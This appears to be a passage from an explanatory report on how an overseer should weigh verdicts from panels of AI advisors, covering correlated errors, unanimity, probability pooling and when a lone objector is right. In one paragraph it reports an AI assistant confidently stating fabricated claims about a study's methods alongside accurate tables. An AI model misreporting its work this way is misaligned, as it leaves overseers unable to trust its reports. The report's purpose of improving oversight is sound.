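The average correlation between pairs of advisors doesn't show how often all the advisors are wrong together, which the overseer needs to know. Suppose three advisors are each wrong on 20 out of 100 changes, and any two of them share exactly five mistakes. If every pair shares the same five, all three advisors are wrong together five times, but if each pair shares a different five, that never happens. The correlation between any two advisors is the same in both cases.

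*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves more generally that, with three or more models, no statistic based on pairs of models can determine how often all of them fail at once. That rate limits how often a panel can be right, because an overseer who always adopts one of the advisors' answers, by voting or any other rule, will be wrong whenever every advisor is wrong.

Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Its prediction was exact for two models but increasingly too low as more were added. Turkmen and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to calculate minimum error rates for large panels, so those rates are probably too low.

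The question format made a large difference to how often every model was wrong. On 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science that 52 models had all answered, at least one model was right every time. When Chen removed the options from the same set of questions and asked for free answers, all the models failed on 10 of 79. With four options and dozens of models, one is likely to pick the right option by luck, so a lone right answer on a multiple-choice test doesn't always mean that the model knew the answer.

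These rates are uncertain because they are based on few joint failures. The mathematics problems had 17, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. On hard programming problems, the task most similar to the payment example, 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 18%.

To explain the pattern, Chen uses a simple model in which a share π of questions defeats every model at once. On the rest, each model fails independently at a rate α. With m models, the all-wrong rate is

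π + (1 − π)αᵐ

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but does nothing to the first.

The same idea applies to the payment panel. Suppose that none of the four approving advisors can see the fault in 5% of faulty changes, perhaps because none knows that a bank can take the money and still respond too late. Each advisor still misses 20% of faults overall, so it must miss about 16% of the others. All four then miss the same fault about 5.1% of the time, compared with 0.16% if they erred independently.

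The effect on the lone objection depends on whether the fifth advisor shares the blind spot. If it doesn't, and still catches 80% of the faults the others miss, the probability that its flag marks a real fault rises from 0.06% to about 2%. If it does share the blind spot, it will never flag the faults inside it. Its flag must then concern something the other four could have seen, and the probability drops to about 0.025%, lower than with full independence. Correlated errors among the majority therefore strengthen an objection only when the objector has some way of avoiding them, such as the bank's documentation.

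A company can look for joint misses in its own records, but it needs a lot of records. If it finds 20 faulty changes and the four advisors never missed one together, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 faulty changes without a joint miss. If 2% of changes are faulty, that means following up nearly 3,000 changes.

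### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Two studies from 2025 looked at whether this problem grows as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and, where data were available, size and architecture.

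Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given the two models' accuracy. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the increase.

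The studies are not fully independent, because both took models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Both also used only multiple-choice questions, and comparing models of different strength at one time is weaker evidence about the future than following models over several years. But newer models show the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic. GPT-4.1 and each Claude model chose the same wrong option more often than chance would produce on questions they both got wrong, though the difference was not statistically significant for the strongest Claude model. Most of these were answers the models gave consistently when asked again. Some of the shared "errors" may have been mistakes in the answer key, since on at least one question every model chose the same alternative to the listed answer.

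*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On questions that some models got wrong, those models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%.

On some of the remaining questions, an overseer could not have been expected to identify the right answer. On at least five questions, exactly one of the 15 models was right. One of those five contained a drafting error, one required a document that the models had not received, and one concerned a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended. With four options, a model that guesses on such a question will be right about a quarter of the time, and an overseer who sees only the votes cannot tell a lucky guess from knowledge.

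On a yes-or-no question such as whether a change is safe, two advisors that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the 60% and 87% figures don't apply directly to the payment example. How often the advisors are wrong about the same change matters more there. Better models can be wrong together less often, even if their remaining mistakes are more alike, because they make fewer mistakes overall.

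Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these two effects. They had pairs of models judge whether fixed claims were true, and defined false agreement as both models accepting a false claim. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

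Suppose two payment advisors each miss 20% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.39. About 10.2% of faults would then be missed by both. Replacing one advisor with an equally good but more different model, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, would cut this to 8.2%. Lowering both miss rates to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.39, would cut it to 7.2%.

The experiments support this. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These results are another reason not to add a weak model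 just for variety.

### Finding shared errors without knowing the answer

An overseer usually learns that four approvals were wrong only after something breaks. Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that can expose some shared errors earlier. The overseer asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. Exactly one of the two is true, so if two models each accept both, they must share an error, and the overseer can detect it without knowing which claim is false.

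For the payment change, the overseer could ask each advisor in one session whether the new code can charge a customer twice, and in another whether it can never do so. If several advisors say yes to both, their approvals deserve very little weight.

The check finds only contradictions. An advisor that wrongly believes the code never charges twice will answer both questions consistently, so the check can't distinguish it from an advisor that is right. On three of the datasets, which covered inferences from text, reading comprehension and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims accepted by both models in a typical pair were false. The contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. On a dataset of simple factual statements, less than 3% of the claims both models accepted were false.

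The researchers also trained a classifier to find the shared errors among accepted claims. It used the models' internal activity, which overseers of commercial models usually can't see. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on data like its training data. On unfamiliar datasets this fell to between 64% and 66%, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better at this task, which suggests there is no special sign of shared error.

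### When unanimity is suspicious

If unanimous verdicts are wrong much more often than we would expect from independent judgments, complete agreement may itself be a reason for doubt. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) express this idea mathematically in *Too good to be true*, using the example of witnesses at a police line-up.

They assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, figures they took or derived from an experiment with a simulated crime. They also assume that the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and that the line-up has a 1% chance of being biased, for instance because the suspect looks different from the others. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, whether the suspect is guilty or innocent.

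The first three identifications raise the probability of guilt from 50% to about 94%, but it never reaches 95%. Honest witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty person, so a long unbroken run of identifications is unlikely in a fair line-up. As the run continues, a biased line-up becomes the better explanation. After ten unanimous witnesses, the probability of guilt has fallen to about 59%, and it keeps falling towards 50% as more witnesses agree.

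Gunn and colleagues connect this to a Talmudic rule that the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had to acquit a defendant whom all its judges found guilty. In their model, a conviction by a large majority with some dissent is more reliable than a unanimous one.

The argument drew criticism at once. A post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, called the mathematics interesting but objected that the paper contains no data from actual line-ups and probably depends heavily on its independence assumptions. One commenter disputed the paper's reading of the Talmud, taking the passage to mean that a court should stay open to new evidence. Another doubted that line-ups ever have enough witnesses for the effect to matter. Gunn and colleagues also point out that if a biased line-up still carries some information about guilt,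 confidence eventually starts to rise again.

For AI advisors, whether the effect matters depends on the size of the panel. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the payment panel is broken in a way that makes every advisor approve, perhaps because they all received an old version of the code, and that otherwise the advisors err independently. After five approvals, the probability that the change is faulty is about 0.03%. That is some 30 times higher than if the panel could not break, but still far below the 2% base rate. Five independent advisors would all approve a sound change 77% of the time, so their agreement is not surprising.

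Fifty advisors who each raise a false alarm on 5% of sound changes would all approve a sound change only about 8% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues note that as a panel of independent advisors grows, the share of dissenters approaches each advisor's error rate. Unanimity among fifty advisors therefore suggests a breakdown, and the probability of a fault rises to about 0.24%. One false alarm would be reassuring, since it would show that at least one advisor had looked at the code.

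Real panels of moderate size show no sign of this reversal. Kohli's nine judges were right more often when they were unanimous than when they split eight to one. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested 34 models on radiology questions and also found that correct majorities were larger than incorrect ones. However, letting the models look up evidence increased their agreement on 106 of 169 questions, including 11 on which the majority was wrong.

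The reliability of a unanimous answer depends heavily on the task. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a unanimous panel of four models was right 99.5% of the time on competition mathematics. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), between 13% and 22% of unanimous answers to three sets of medical questions were wrong, as were 79% on a set of expert-level questions. The medical panels apparently consisted of repeated answers from a single model, which would make shared errors more likely. The number of possible wrong answers also matters. A mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, and models that get it wrong usually give different ones, so their disagreement reveals the error. On graduate-level science questions, the four-model panel agreed on the same wrong answer 3% of the time. A safe-or-unsafe question has only one possible wrong answer, so it is more like the science questions than the mathematics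 problems.

*Unanimously Wrong* also tested unanimous answers by searching for evidence against them, showing the model that evidence and asking again. Wrong answers changed in 14% to 27% of cases and correct ones in 3% to 6%. A changed answer was therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers did not change. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without new evidence changed none of 746 unanimous answers.

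### What still favours the majority

The lone objector is still usually wrong. In Kohli's eight-to-one splits, the objector was wrong at least 79% of the time, and in the payment example with two voices, it is wrong more than 98% of the time. An overseer who sided with every lone objection would make far more mistakes than one who always followed the majority.

A panel's best member often does at least as well as the majority, because weaker members can outvote it. Kohli's nine judges scored 72.0% together, while the best of them scored 71.8% alone. On the three other tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. In the Colombian study, the best model was right on 90.5% of the questions and the majority on 84.3%. Chen tried all 455 ways of choosing three models from a pool of 15. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points below the best of the three on hard questions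 and 2 points below on easier ones.

These comparisons are a little unfair to the majority, because the researchers used the right answers to identify the best model, and someone choosing in advance might pick a worse one. In the Colombian study, the majority beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a good choice for an overseer with no record of how each had performed.

The payment calculation so far has given every advisor the same error rates, but an overseer who has such a record can use the objector's own rates instead. Suppose the four approvals count as two voices, as before. If the objector is an unusually good reviewer that flags 90% of faulty changes and only 1% of sound ones, the probability of a fault is about 7.5% instead of 1.4%. If the objector flags 60% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones, the probability is about 0.3%.

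## Combining probabilities when one advisor is far from the rest

A flag or an approval doesn't show how sure the advisor is. Suppose instead that each of the five payment advisors gives a probability that the change is faulty, and four say 5% while the fifth says 60%. Whether to trust an advisor's stated confidence is a separate problem, but even if the overseer accepts all five numbers, the standard ways of pooling them give very different answers.

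| Pooling rule | Five separate voices | The four count as one voice |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 32.5% |
| Mean of log-odds | 9% | 22% |
| Plain mean | 16% | 32.5% |

### What each rule assumes

The median is the middle value, so it would stay at 5% whether the fifth advisor said 6% or 99%. That is useful when an outlying number is probably a mistake, such as an advisor giving the probability that the change is safe instead of the probability that it is unsafe. But on a panel of five, it means that a lone objection never has an effect.

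The plain mean is right if the overseer thinks one advisor has the correct picture of the change but the overseer has no idea which. The right estimate then has a four in five chance of being 5% and a one in five chance of being 60%, so the mean is 16%. The other four advisors can't cancel out a confident objection, because the mean would still be 12% even if they all said 0%.

To get the mean of log-odds, the overseer converts each probability to log-odds, averages them and converts the result back:

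(4 × (−2.94) + 0.41) / 5 ≈ −2.27, or about 9%

This rule suits advisors who look at the same evidence and differ only through random errors of judgement that are as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It gives a lot of influence to anyone who is nearly certain. If one of the four said 0.01% instead of 5%, the pooled figure would drop from 9% to about 3%, while the plain mean would only drop from 16% to 15%.

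*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared these rules using 15 language models and 94 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, all settled after the models' training data ended. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The plain mean scored 0.313, the median scored 0.343, and the mean of log-odds did worse than both. This is weak support for the plain mean, because answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The models had to answer without searching the internet and knew little about these questions, so a rule that stayed close to 50% had an advantage. The rules might rank differently for a panel that has read the payment code.

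### Weights for correlated errors

Counting the four as one advisor is a crude correction, since they are probably neither copies of each other nor fully independent. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), the economists Bates and Granger worked out a more exact method for two forecasts of the same quantity. They argued against keeping only the better forecast, because the discarded one "nearly always contains some useful independent information".

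Suppose the two forecasts are right on average, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that minimises it:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

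To apply this to the payment panel, assume that all five advisors are equally accurate, with an error variance of 1. The errors of the four agreeing advisors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and none with the fifth's. Since the four are interchangeable, they should get equal weights, so the overseer can treat their average as a single forecast. Its error variance is (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.85, which is barely better than one advisor alone. The fifth advisor's weight is then

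0.85 / (0.85 + 1) ≈ 0.46

The dissenting advisor now gets about 46% of the weight, up from 20% under equal weights, and each of the other four gets about 13.5%. Averaging the probabilities with these weights gives about 30%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 20%. The expected squared error is 21% lower than with equal weights.

The 0.8 is slightly higher than the 0.75 that Turkmen and colleagues found typical of models from the same developer. The fifth advisor's extra weight depends on whether it is as accurate as the others. If its typical error were twice as large as theirs, its weight would fall to about 17.5%, below the 20% it would have under equal weights.

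### Why estimated weights are unstable

In practice, a company has to estimate the correlations from past cases, and small mistakes in the estimates can change the weights a lot. Suppose one advisor has a typical error of 1 and another has a typical error of 1.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the weaker advisor a weight of 8%. At 0.9, the weight is −29%. A negative weight means that the overseer uses the weaker forecast to estimate the error both advisors share, then subtracts that estimate from the stronger forecast. This works well only if the correlation really is 0.9.

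Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, combined forecasts of growth in US gross national product from four econometric models whose errors had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. With weights estimated from the previous 20 quarters, the minimum-error method did worse than a plain average in seven of eight sets of forecasts. The plain average had a mean squared error 17.6% lower. In one case, weights estimated from just five quarters ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The four models forecast growth between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the combined forecast was −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%.

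*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) recounts that economists have found the same thing so often that they call it the forecast combination puzzle. Clemen and Winkler got good results from two simple remedies: ignoring the correlations and weighting the models by accuracy alone, or pulling the estimated weights towards equality.

Both remedies would bring the fifth payment advisor's weight back towards 20%, even if the other four are nearly copies. Clemen and Winkler also suggest treating forecasters as interchangeable only within groups of the same type, which suits the payment panel better. The overseer would put the four similar advisors in one group and estimate a single correlation for it, instead of ten correlations among all five advisors. With 20 past cases, a measured correlation of 0.8 could easily reflect a true value anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92. Over that range, the fifth advisor's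 weight only moves between 40% and 48%, as long as it is as accurate as each of the others and independent of them.

Douven's results somewhat support learning the weights when there is more history. He fitted a weight for each of the 15 models to 160 earlier questions, and the weighted combination scored 0.241 on the 94 new ones. Large weights tended to go to models whose errors were unlike the other models' errors, and had almost no relation to accuracy. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights. However, 0.241 is only slightly better than the score from always answering 50%. A formula that used only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku 4.5's answers scored 0.243, and it can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from keeping the probabilities near 50%.

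### Extremising

Unless some of the weights are negative, an average falls between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be too cautious. Suppose three advisors all start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Any average of their forecasts is 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so all three multiply them by about 12.7, which gives a probability of 93%.

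Extremising corrects for this by moving a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In this example, a power of 3 gives exactly the right answer. If the three advisors were copies that had all found the same piece of evidence, 70% would already be right, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. The correct power for n advisors therefore ranges from 1 for copies to n for advisors with entirely separate evidence.

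*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives this difference in information as one reason for extremising. The other is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 2%, a random error can push a forecast up much further than down, which pulls the plain mean towards 50% but doesn't affect the median in this way.

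Choosing the power is difficult. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that the power gives the forecaster one more number to adjust, which is a reason to be sceptical of powers that worked well on past questions. Sometimes a pooled forecast should even move towards 50%, a possibility that *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines. Douven's models were an example, since replacing their average with 50% would have improved the score.

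In the payment example, extremising away from 50% would be a mistake. Squaring the odds of the 9% forecast would bring it down to about 1% and nearly erase the objection. But only 2% of changes are faulty, so 2% is the natural starting point. An advisor that knows this and still says 5% has found something that multiplies the odds of a fault by about 2.6. The fifth advisor, at 60%, has found something that multiplies them by 73.5. If all five are well calibrated and have separate evidence, the odds of a fault are

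(1/49) × 2.58⁴ × 73.5 ≈ 66

The combined probability is 98.5%, even though four of the five advisors said 5%. If those four share the same evidence, the overseer should count it only once, which lowers the probability to about 79%.

These figures are far higher than any average because multiplying treats the five numbers as separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, while averaging treats them as conflicting readings of the same evidence. The result also depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If the advisors had assumed that 10% of changes are faulty, a forecast of 5% would be mildly reassuring, and combining the five forecasts as separate evidence would give a probability of only 7%. The overseer should therefore ask each advisor what base rate it assumed and what evidence moved it from there. A model may also write "5%" simply to mean "unlikely", in which case the number shouldn't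 be counted as evidence.

### Weighting advisors by what they add

Another approach is to judge advisors by how much they have improved the group's past forecasts. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, score a group's mean forecast from 0 to 100. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 minus 100 times the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a 50% forecast always scores 75. A forecaster's contribution is the group's score with them minus its score without them, averaged over the questions they answered.

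If the payment change is faulty, the fifth advisor's objection raises the group's score by about 20 points, from 9.8 to 29.4. If the change is sound, the objection lowers the score by about 2.3 points, from 99.8 to 97.4. An advisor that keeps making lone objections like this one therefore raises the group's average score if more than about 10.5% of them are right.

Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions. They tested this method on 1,233 volunteers forecasting current events and on professional forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. The method beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy, probably because forecasters tend to do well and badly on the same questions, so their individual scores look alike. Weighting by contribution favors people who are right when most of the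 group is wrong. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

A company may drop a lone objector too early. Suppose 15% of an advisor's lone objections are right, which is enough to make them worthwhile. There is still about a one in five chance that its first ten will all be wrong. If the company dropped the advisor then, it would lose the one most likely to catch what the others miss, so it should wait for a longer record before setting any advisor's weight to zero.

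### The surprisingly popular answer

All the methods so far need either a judgement about how the advisors are related or a record of past cases. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can work on a single question with no record. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

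Prelec and colleagues' main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people will get it wrong. To show why knowing what others will answer helps, Prelec and colleagues compare this question with one most people get right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In their mathematical model, ideally rational people answer both questions.

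| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, so no rule based only on votes and confidence can get both right. People's predictions of how others would vote distinguish the two. For Philadelphia, people expected 19% to vote no and 33% did, so the minority answer wins.

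Across 490 real questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on a set of general knowledge questions. The rule also helped with the prices of artworks. Almost everyone knows that expensive art is rare, so each voter leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. For an artwork worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

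The rule's guarantee applies to large groups, and the rule can fail badly on a panel of five. The payment advisors from the earlier calculations flag 80% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. An advisor that approves would predict that about 5% of the others will object, and one that objects would predict about 23%. When one advisor objects and four approve, the average prediction is 9% but 20% actually object, so the surprisingly popular answer is "faulty". If the advisors err independently, the true probability of a fault is only 0.06%. A single objection on a panel of five is already 20% of the votes, so the rule would choose the objector's answer after almost every false alarm.

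### Adapting the rule to language models

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods for panels of language models. The first, Optimal Weight, gives each model a weight based on its accuracy. For questions with two possible answers, the weight is the log-odds of the model being right. A model with 90% accuracy gets 2.20 and a model with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so the strong model outweighs four weak ones, whose weights add up to 1.62. If the four each had 70% accuracy, their weights would add up to 3.39 and they would outweigh the strong model.

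Ai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate, assuming that the models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed and that each model is equally accurate whichever answer is right. The second assumption doesn't suit the payment panel, because an advisor can be excellent at judging sound changes and poor at judging faulty ones. An overseer who knows an advisor's accuracy on each kind of change should use likelihood ratios instead.

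The second method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, uses how often the models have agreed on many past questions, so nobody needs to know their accuracy. Ai and colleagues first used these agreement rates to build a version of Prelec's rule that doesn't require asking the models for predictions, and found that it can fail. In their example, two models are always right and two are guessing. On one question, the two that are always right answer A and the two that are guessing answer B.

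1. Prelec's rule uses each model's answer to predict the others'. Since the perfect models always agree, their two answers raise the predicted support for A to 2.33 votes. A gets only 2, so the rule picks B, which is wrong.
2. The inverse rule makes the prediction as if every model had given the opposite answer. The predicted support for A is then 1.67 votes. A gets more than that, so the rule picks A.

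Prelec's rule was designed to correct a bias that many people in a crowd share. Ai and colleagues argue that capable language models have less of this bias, so the correction mostly penalises good models for agreeing with one another. They prove that the right answer's average lead is largest under the inverse rule, smaller under majority voting and smallest under Prelec's rule. Real panels followed this pattern only partly. Among 16 panels of four models, Prelec's rule beat majority voting in 15 at choosing the better of two chatbot responses, in four at predicting whether women in an Indian health programme would listen to their next recorded message, and in none on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions.

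To use Optimal Weight without an answer key, Ai and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy from the agreement rates. One version, OW-L, beat majority voting in 47 of 48 comparisons, and the inverse rule did so in 46. For the panel with the strongest model from each of four families, the gains were small:

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Optimal Weight (OW-L) | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
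| Better chatbot response | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Exam questions | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

These gains probably have little to do with lone objectors. The two best models in this panel were almost equally accurate, so neither could outweigh three others that agreed. Most of the improvement must have come from ties, which majority voting breaks at random. The same is true of a harder set of exam questions, on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, so majority voting could only be right by breaking a two-to-two tie correctly. It was right on 17% of these questions, and Optimal Weight was right on 25%.

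Estimating accuracy from agreement could also underrate a lone objector when the other advisors are copies of one another. Suppose four copies are right 70% of the time and an independent fifth advisor is right 90% of the time. Because the copies always agree, the method would estimate their accuracy at 100%. The fifth advisor agrees with them 66% of the time, so the method would put its accuracy at 66% and follow the copies every time. Ai and colleagues' methods still beat majority voting on panels that included a strong and a weak model from the same family, but those models were far from being copies. An overseer whose advisors are closely related should therefore check their accuracy on at least some cases with known answers.

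## Judging the objection on its content and its source

The fifth advisor's flag has so far had a likelihood ratio of 16, averaged over everything the advisor flags. Sometimes the advisor names the exact step that fails, and sometimes it only warns that retrying payments is risky. Suppose it raises a specific objection to 60% of faulty changes and 1% of sound ones, and a vague objection to another 20% of faulty changes and 4% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 60 for a specific objection and 5 for a vague one. If the four approvals count as two independent ones, the probability of a fault is about 5% after a specific objection and 0.5% after a vague one, instead of 1.4% for both.

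An objection probably deserves more weight than average if it names an error others can check, draws on information the other advisors lacked, or comes from an advisor with a good record on similar changes. Persistence and stated confidence are also somewhat informative, but less than people tend to assume.

### Errors that someone can check

The fifth advisor claims that a slow bank may already have taken the money. An engineer can test this by simulating a bank that takes a payment but replies after the time limit, and then counting the charges. If the customer pays twice, the objection is right, however many advisors approved. If the customer pays once, this version of the fault is much less likely, though a real bank may behave differently from the simulated one.

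A convincing argument is much weaker evidence than a test. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's explanation helps readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged correctly 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the explanation. In larger tests with language models as the readers, explanations from more accurate models were usually less helpful, mainly because readers were worse at judging the wrong answers.

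Two methods that added outside information helped, but changing the style of the explanations or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence didn't. For mathematics, the researchers compared the explanation with the model's other attempts at the problem, and for factual questions they added the results of a fact check. The overseer of the payment system should likewise look for something outside the objection itself, such as a test result or a page of the bank's documentation.

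Sánchez (2026) argues in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that every claim needs a "receipt", a pointer to evidence that a third party can open and check. A citation isn't enough, because the cited document may not support the claim. While Claude Fable 5 was helping with the paper, it gave Sánchez accurate tables of results and three false claims about how the study worked, all in the same confident tone. When challenged, it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single incident, but it shows why the overseer should check each part of an objection separately. The fifth advisor may quote the bank's time limit correctly but misread the code that retries the payment.

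### Private information and past record

If only the fifth advisor had the bank's documentation, the overseer can give it to the other four in new sessions and ask the original question again, without mentioning the objection. If several of them now object, the missing documentation probably explains the disagreement.

An advisor's record is most useful when it covers the same kind of change. Suppose 25% of the fifth advisor's flags have been right overall, but three of its four flags on retry code were right. Four cases are too few to justify using 75%. A simple compromise is to add ten imaginary flags that were right at the overall rate, which gives (3 + 2.5) / (4 + 10), or about 39%. The odds of a fault are then nearly double those for an average flag from this advisor, before the overseer takes the approvals into account. Choosing ten is a judgement about how much evidence it should take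 to move away from the average.

### Persistence under repeated questioning

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, gives overseers a good reason not to drop an objection when the objector backs down after being asked "Are you sure?" Seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then after seeing one another's verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. On the 291 pieces of code with usable answers in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

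Shu then asked the models to reconsider without showing them anything from the others. This alone produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. A model that withdraws its objection may therefore be reacting to the request to reconsider rather than to a mistake it found in its argument.

An advisor's refusal to change its answer within the same conversation is also weak evidence, because it can depend on whether the first answer is still visible to the model, as it did in Ni and Zou's tests.

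Asking an advisor the original question several times in fresh sessions is more informative than asking how confident it is. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared the two methods in small Qwen2.5 models. They took ten answers to each question and measured how much the answers agreed. On 842 questions, agreement was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

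Consistent answers can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that models were more often right when their repeated answers agreed, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, yet its consistency was the weakest predictor of whether it was right. Even when at least 80% of its answers agreed, it was wrong 48% of the time.

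If the fifth advisor objects in nine out of ten fresh sessions, the objection isn't a fluke, but it could come from a consistent misunderstanding. If it objects in only two, the objection should count for less as a vote. The double charge is still worth testing, because a subtle fault may be easy to miss but easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

### Minority Sentinel

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, looked for signs in a debate that the minority is right. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions, first alone and then over two rounds of debate. After the debate, the models were split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of them (25.5%).

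The researchers then trained a classifier to decide when to overturn the majority. Its results varied a lot between the six sets of questions, as did the minority's success rate:

| Question set | Splits | Minority right | Classifier's reversals (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 115 | 47% | 3 / 2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 33 | 42% | 5 / 0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76 | 28% | 3 / 0 |
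| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76 | 21% | 11 / 0 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 236 | 21% | 16 / 7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 150 | 14% | 1 / 0 |

The classifier did best on school mathematics, where an objector can point to a specific wrong calculation. On everyday reasoning, the minority was right almost half the time, but the classifier could rarely identify those cases.

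He and colleagues compared the classifier with simpler policies:

| Policy | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in overall accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| Let GPT-4o read the debate and decide | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Use only the gap in reasoning quality | 7 | 3 | +0.2 |
| Use the classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

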